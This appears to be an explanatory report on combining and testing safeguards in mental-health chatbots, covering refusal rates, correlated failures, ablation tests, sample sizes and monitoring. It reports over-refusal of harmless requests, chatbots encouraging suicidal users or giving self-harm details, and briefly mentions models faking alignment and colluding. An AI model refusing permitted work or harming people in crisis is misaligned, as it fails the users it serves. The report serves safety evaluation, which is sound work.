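Because the safeguards tended to refuse the same harmless requests, their combined refusal rate should have been no higher than 60 per cent. Together they refused another 23 requests that none of them had refused alone. These new refusals came from combining two safeguards that change how the model generates its answer instead of just blocking it. On a second set of 400 harmless requests, the refusal rate predicted from testing each safeguard separately was 90 per cent, but the full product refused 99.5 per cent.

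These rates are far higher than anything in current consumer products, and the model is old, but the problem would arise wherever safeguards affect each other. The formulas for joint misses and accumulated false alarms both assume that each safeguard works the same whether or not the others are present. That assumption fails when the code inserts a reminder into the model's input.

### Whether training methods share failures

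A developer may also combine several methods of training one model and think of each as a layer. Dung and Mai (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that this layering can be an illusion. They write about catastrophes caused by highly capable AI systems, but the same reasoning applies to consumer advice.

If ten methods each fail 10 per cent of the time and fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, the combination fails 10 per cent of the time, the same as a single method. The risk therefore depends heavily on which conditions would defeat several methods at once.

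Dung and Mai compare seven methods against seven such conditions. Three of the methods are cheap to add to today's models: training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- The model's abilities outgrow the feedback, or jump ahead of it.
- The model learns to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
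- Later training on a narrow task makes it behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as writing one.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

The overlap is unsurprising because all three methods use feedback to adjust a model after its initial training. Some other methods overlap much less. For example, debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, and representation engineering, which directly alters a model's internal activity, share only the last condition.

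The last two conditions on the list apply to ordinary advisors. Human and AI raters may both reward a wrong dose if it looks plausible. A model trained on clearly worded messages may respond badly to strange ones, whether the feedback came from people or an AI. Adding AI feedback to human feedback can improve a model, but a maker shouldn't count it as a second layer.

The analysis is based on reasoning instead of measurement, and its authors call it exploratory. It weights remote and likely dangers equally. Some of its judgements are also unsettled. The table lists iterated amplification, in which people break tasks into pieces for AI systems, as free of problems with deception and collusion, but the authors write in the text that it may be prone to both. Two methods can be vulnerable to the same condition and still fail on different cases, so counting shared conditions can't replace counting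 the cases that both miss.

They think researchers should often prefer a method that fails in different ways over one that fails less often but in familiar ways. This recommendation does have some experimental support. As a small example, Yang's crude list of 50 patterns caught a few cases that groups of much more accurate judges had missed.

### Choosing safeguards that miss different cases

When adding a safeguard, a maker can vary how the safeguard works, which part of the conversation it checks, what data it is trained on, and which company builds it.

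The option with the best evidence is to add a safeguard that works differently from the existing ones, provided the new safeguard is competent at the subject. In a health advisor, this might be code that searches a draft for calorie figures or compares a dose with the official label. Such checks are narrow, but they don't depend on a model's interpretation of the situation.

Giving the safeguards different parts of the conversation is probably just as useful, although the evidence is less direct. Ash's chat model, for instance, recognised one user's private code because its input included the user's earlier explanation of the symbols. A shorter input can also help, because chat models tend to become less reliable as conversations grow, and a classifier that reads only the last few messages avoids that problem.

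A classifier that reads the whole conversation may also weaken as the conversation gets longer. *LongGuard* (2026) compares 15 safety classifiers on increasingly long texts and sorts them into five patterns. Some collapsed, some stopped producing usable verdicts, and some overlooked material in the middle. Two, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard, stayed robust. A maker whose model weakens in long conversations should choose a classifier that stays robust on long texts, or run one classifier on recent messages and another on the whole conversation.

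Different training data helps only if it covers the cases that the first safeguard tends to get wrong, so collecting more ordinary examples from a new source may change little. It would be better to train the classifier on conversations that the chat model has handled badly. Clinicians who did not write the model's training examples should label these conversations, so that one group's blind spot doesn't end up in both safeguards.

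Choosing a different company is the easiest change to make and, for language models, the least effective. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven companies the task of deciding how one sentence relates to another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

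effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average φ)

The nine AI judges provide as much information as about 2.18 independent ones. Adding more similar judges could never raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6, where φ is the correlation between the judges' errors. On this task the panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 per cent of the time. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9 per cent of cases.

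Yang also found that a judge from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek were together worth 1.26 layers, no better than two judges from Anthropic. Using a second company does little to stop two language models from misreading the same message, though it makes one company's outage or faulty update less likely to disable both safeguards.

Kohli's result also affects how a maker measures joint misses. If a panel of language models decides which conversations are risky, the count will omit the cases that all of them overlook, and the safeguards will look safer than they are. So people have to label at least a random sample. The maker can then list the conversations its current product missed and try each candidate safeguard on them. The best addition is the one that catches the most of those conversations at an acceptable rate of false alarms, even if another candidate has a better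 overall score.

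## Testing the whole product before and after release

A maker may know how often the safeguards fail, separately and together, without knowing how the finished app treats someone in distress. That depends on details most published scores leave out, such as the current system prompt, the classifier's threshold and whether the banner fits on a small phone screen.

### Why a model's score is not the product's score

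Researchers usually test a model through an API, without the system prompt, classifiers or banner in the company's own app. Anthropic leaves the system prompt out of its main suicide and self-harm tests to see the model's underlying tendencies more clearly. This helps the people who train the model, but Claude.ai users always use it with a system prompt.

The finished product can be safer than the bare model, as Fable 5.1 was in long conversations about suicide, or less safe, as Sonnet 4.6 seemed to be on child safety. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of Ash with general-purpose models doesn't measure the effect of either side's product safeguards, because they ran published tests through APIs. A rival model with a good therapeutic prompt might have scored higher.

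Even a score for the full product goes out of date quickly. Anthropic notes in its June 2026 system card that prompts and classifier settings vary between its products and change on a different schedule from its models, so its results for Fable 5 describe only early June. A maker should record the date of each test and the version of every safeguard in it.

### A test plan

The plan uses one set of conversations throughout:

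1. Collect risky, harmless and ambiguous cases. Include single messages, long conversations, and cases in which the user returns in a new chat.
2. Test each safeguard alone.
3. Test the complete product through the same app that the public uses.
4. Remove one safeguard at a time from the complete product and repeat the test.

The last step is a removal test, or ablation. The invented numbers below show how the results might look. A failure means a dangerous answer or no timely pointer to help, and a disruption means a needless refusal, block or banner.

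| Version tested | Failures in 1,000 risky conversations | Disruptions in 1,000 harmless ones |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 150 | 1 |
| Complete product | 20 | 30 |
| Without the written rules | 45 | 27 |
| Without the input classifier and banner | 60 | 20 |
| Without the check on the draft | 21 | 16 |

The check on the draft prevents one failure and disrupts 14 harmless conversations. It prevents so few failures because the model rarely writes a dangerous draft once it has its rules. The check might have looked indispensable if it had been tested alone on answers the model wrote without those rules. Before removing the check, the maker should read the conversation in which it prevented a failure. If the check blocked a draft that gave a lethal dose, raising its threshold may be better than removing it.

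Because every version gets the same conversations, the maker can concentrate on those where the result changed. Gupta, Surolia and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health*, did this at Wysa, a company that makes a mental-health chatbot. They tested retrieval, in which the system looks up messages that clinicians have already labelled and shows them to the model before it labels a new one. Six models labelled 1,680 messages with and without this help. For Claude Sonnet 4, retrieval corrected 184 labels and spoiled 76. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only those two numbers:

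χ² = (184 − 76)² / (184 + 76) = 44.9

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about one time in 20, so the gain is probably real. For GPT-5 mini, the counts were 114 and 87, which give a value of 3.6, just below that threshold.

Overall accuracy can hide important changes. With retrieval, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy hardly changed, going from 77.9 to 76.9 per cent. But the model recognised 86 per cent of panic attacks, up from 56, and wrongly labelled 25 per cent of harmless messages as risky, up from 10. A maker needs to see both changes to decide whether retrieval is worthwhile.

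Gupta and colleagues warn that their figures describe retrieval alone, because they switched off the rule-based filters, fixed escalation steps and human review in Wysa's product. If the filters already catch the same messages, retrieval will add less to the full product. Areias and colleagues give a similar warning about their safety layer. It cut the estimated share of GPT-5-chat responses that psychologists would find too weak from 31.5 to 6.2 per cent. But they used the model through an API, and a consumer product with its own instructions might have gained less.

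Long conversations are expensive to test, but testing only short ones misses too many failures. *MHSafeEval* (2026) describes an automated search for harmful behaviour in simulated counselling. The search drew harmful behaviour from Gemini 2.5 in 98 per cent of cases with multi-turn conversations and in only 16 per cent without them. Ordinary users would meet far fewer failures, because the search is designed to provoke them. It also succeeded 97 per cent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that refused most often, so a high refusal rate is not good evidence of safety.

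Engineers can test rules written in code by checking each combination of device, language and country after every update. Tests that remove a safeguard should use simulated or stored conversations, because switching it off in the live product would put real people at risk.

### Three outside evaluations

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested bare models. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) and Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* of Claude (2026) tested finished products.

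| Evaluation | What it tested | Users | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley and colleagues | Three bare models | Ten simulated adults | Six clinicians and four LLM judges |
| Liao and colleagues | Six products | Six simulated people aged 13 to 68 | One LLM judge |
| Common Sense Media | Claude's website and apps | Testers posing as teenagers | The organisation's reviewers |

In a study published in February 2026, Bentley and colleagues at the mental-health company Spring Health checked an automated test called VERA-MH. They simulated 90 conversations of up to 20 turns, 30 each with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians rated each conversation on whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and kept within the limits of an AI. Of the 1,350 ratings, 31 per cent were "best practice" and 24 per cent were "high potential for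 harm".

According to the GPT-4o judge, the chatbot failed in half of the conversations to establish whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. In 12 per cent, it failed to name a specific 24-hour crisis service. A good banner could supply that helpline, so the VERA-MH result understates how well a product with one would do on the second measure. The result on the first measure is probably fair, because a banner can't ask users whether they are at risk.

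Liao and colleagues, most of them at Singapore's media regulator, published their test in October 2026. They ran 960 conversations of 20 turns through public interfaces, so each product's own prompt and filters were active. The simulated users either had suicidal thoughts or were planning suicide. GPT-5.4 then marked each reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as confirming that a hopeless belief is true or presenting the chatbot as better than human company. The main measure was the share of conversations with at least five such marks:

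| Product | Conversations with five or more marks |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "bully" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The large gaps are convincing, but the order of the best two models isn't. Each figure comes from 120 conversations. GPT-5.5 had 20 bad conversations and Claude had 12, a difference that chance could easily produce.

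Recognising a crisis did not guarantee a safe answer. Grok fully recognised the risk in 85 per cent of conversations but still did badly in most. It did badly in 65 per cent of conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts and 100 per cent with users who were planning suicide, while GPT-5.5's rate fell from 23 to 10 per cent. Makers should report results for the two groups separately.

In one conversation with the Character.AI friend, a content filter activated at turn 18, ten turns after the simulated man first disclosed his preparations. At turn 19 the character kept encouraging him. Testing the model without the filter, or only confirming that the filter existed, would not have shown how little the filter did.

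Common Sense Media tested Claude from January to 25 February 2026, using accounts with false ages to represent users aged 13 to 17. The testers tried free and paid accounts, with web search and memory both on and off. When they signalled a crisis, Claude showed a panel from which they could call or text 988, and it held its position when they pushed back. The organisation called this response strong and consistent.

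But starting a new chat often cleared the safety context. Even with the memory feature on, testers who had shown signs of suicidal thoughts could then get detailed information about harmful substances that Claude had just refused to give. Testing a single conversation, however long, can't reveal this problem.

Claude also kept talking to testers after substantial evidence that they were teenagers, although Anthropic says it disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. The review needed to confirm this may take longer than a test session. The web version, Common Sense Media's *Claude*, adds a case in which Claude explained how to hide scars before asking whether they came from self-harm. The assessment rated Claude a moderate risk and advised teenagers not to use it for emotional support. Its main findings use words such as "often" and "not consistently", so a maker can use them to decide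 what to investigate but not to measure how frequent the failures are.

### How many conversations are enough

If a product fails in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, the 95 per cent upper bound:

p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The last column below assumes that 1.5 million people a week each have one risky conversation, in line with the earlier estimate for ChatGPT.

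| Conversations without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.5% | 7,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 150 |

To show that a product fails less than once in 10,000 risky conversations, a maker therefore needs to test 30,000 of them without a failure. With one failure, it needs about 47,000, and with two, about 63,000. Even a product that fails once in 20,000 conversations, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 without a failure, so it is better to plan a larger test that allows a few.

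The conversations also have to be independent, and simulated ones rarely are. If a model mishandles one simulated widow, it will probably mishandle her again with slightly different wording. Survey statisticians correct for this with a formula:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of conversations per scenario and ρ is how strongly their results correlate. Suppose a maker runs 300 scenarios 100 times each, and ρ is 0.1. The 30,000 conversations provide about as much information as 2,750 independent ones. If none of them fails, the maker can rule out failure rates above roughly 1 in 900. Adding new scenarios would lower that limit much more than repeating the old ones.

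Clinicians can't grade tests of this size before every release, because 30,000 conversations at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours. It is more practical for LLM judges to screen every conversation and for clinicians to read the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest.

### Simulated users and LLM judges

The AI judges in VERA-MH agreed well with the clinicians. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians scored 0.77 with one another, and the GPT-4o judge scored 0.81 with their majority view. However, depending on the model, the judges caught only 77 to 85 per cent of the ratings that clinicians had marked as high potential for harm, and missing these is the kind of error that matters most.

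A clean test is less informative if the judge misses some failures. If the judge catches a share s of them, the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean conversations rises from 3 / n to 3 / (n × s). With a judge that catches 77 per cent, a maker would need about 39,000 clean conversations instead of 30,000 to establish the same bound. This assumes that the judge misses failures at random, but it is more likely to miss subtle ones.

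Bentley and colleagues advise against letting one model, or one model family, grade itself. Liao and colleagues used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, to judge a product that runs on another OpenAI model, and acknowledge that a single judge may be biased. Six experts approved nearly all the definitions in the grading guide, but their approval doesn't show how accurately GPT-5.4 applied them. Two of the six rejected the definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most in companion apps when users moved from thoughts to planning. The researchers later revised the guide. Bias seems unlikely to explain the gap between 10 and 90 per cent, but smaller differences need checking against human ratings of the actual conversations.

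Clinicians in the VERA-MH study found the simulated users mostly realistic as people with mental-health concerns but only somewhat realistic in how they wrote, and noticed that they repeated themselves. The researchers had told each simulated user how openly to talk about suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' ratings matched that instruction only 37 per cent of the time. When the clinicians disagreed with the intended level of risk, they usually judged it to be lower.

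As a result, a test designed to include many guarded, high-risk users may contain few of them. Clinicians should label the finished conversations, and the maker should count cases by those labels. Spring Health has since given its simulated users a memory of what they have already said, which seems to reduce the repetition. Real users also do things that the simulations leave out, such as closing the app halfway through or coming back drunk at three in the morning, and only monitoring can show how the product responds.

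### Monitoring after release

Random audits are the best way to find failures that nobody reported. Reviewers should sample from all of the product's conversations, as the Ash audit did, and not only from those a classifier has flagged. Regular small audits can reveal changes between releases, which a single large audit can't.

A classifier can stop working without raising an error, and the sudden fall in flags can look like good news. If flags arrive independently, the chance of seeing none in a given period is e^(−expected flags). When the usual rate would have produced seven, that chance is about 1 in 1,100, which is a sensible point for an alarm. An app with 200 flags an hour would reach that point in about two minutes. A small app with six a day would take 28 hours, so its engineers need another method. They can send a test message with a known risk through the live system every few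 minutes and check that the banner appears. They should also count flags separately for each language and app version, since a fault in one may barely change the total.

The maker should rerun its tests whenever a model, prompt, threshold or supplier changes, because a change that seems unrelated to safety can still affect someone in crisis. For example, Willison found that Fable 5's prompt let Claude end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning, and that Fable 5.1's prompt no longer encouraged this. Frightened people sometimes swear at a chatbot, so the test set should include users who are both angry and at risk. A few hundred cases may be enough for a small edit to the prompt, but a new model should be tested on the full set.

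When something goes wrong, the maker should keep the conversation as a permanent test. *DelusionEval* (2026) provides a method that uses real transcripts from people who reported psychological harm linked to a chatbot. For each user message, the model under test receives the original conversation up to that point and writes one reply, which an LLM judge scores. The next test returns to the original transcript instead of continuing from the new reply. Every model therefore gets the same test, but the method can't show whether a better reply at turn 3 would have changed what the person wrote at turn 4. The main test uses extracts of up to 20 messages because reliably removing personal details from longer ones was not feasible. To test the whole product, a maker would also send the messages through its classifier and check which banners appear.

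None of this works unless somebody has to respond. The owner of each safeguard should be a named person with the authority to act:

| Safeguard | Warning sign | What its owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | More bad answers in the random audit | Return users to the previous model |
| Written rules | An edit that nobody has tested | Restore the last tested version |
| Classifier | Fewer flags or more time-outs | Repair it, and show the banner to more users meanwhile |
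| Referral | Fewer banners than scores above the threshold, or a dead helpline number | Fix the display or the directory |

A fifth person should be responsible for how well the four safeguards work together, because all four owners can meet their own targets while the number of people missed by all four safeguards rises.

### What outsiders cannot check

Outside testers can see that a product failed but usually can't tell why. Liao and colleagues write that they can't tell from their data whether the failures came from training, system prompts, product design or something else. They also note that companion apps change without public version numbers, so another team may not be able to repeat the test on the same version.

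Outsiders can run a rough removal test on Claude. They could send the same conversations to the model through the API, first without and then with Anthropic's published prompt, and then to the Claude.ai app. The difference between the first two sets of responses would show roughly what the written rules add, although the published prompt is incomplete. The app also adds classifiers, a banner, memory and perhaps unpublished instructions, so any further difference would be hard to attribute to one of them. If a company doesn't publish its prompts, outsiders can't make even the first comparison.

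Other questions can be answered only with the company's own records. A tester can count how often a banner appears in a simulated crisis, but not how often it fails to appear for real users. Outside testers also can't see the scores, thresholds and time-outs, or what reviewers did with a flagged conversation. New test accounts lack the history that may affect an alert. The Youth AI Safety Institute had this problem when it tested ChatGPT's messages to parents.

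A company could answer many of these questions without releasing anyone's conversations. It could publish its removal tests with the number of cases in each, the misses its random audits found, and the dates it changed a model, prompt or threshold. California's independent audits of chatbots that children use, due by 2029, will be much more useful if the auditors can switch safeguards off in a test copy of the product and draw their own random sample of conversations.
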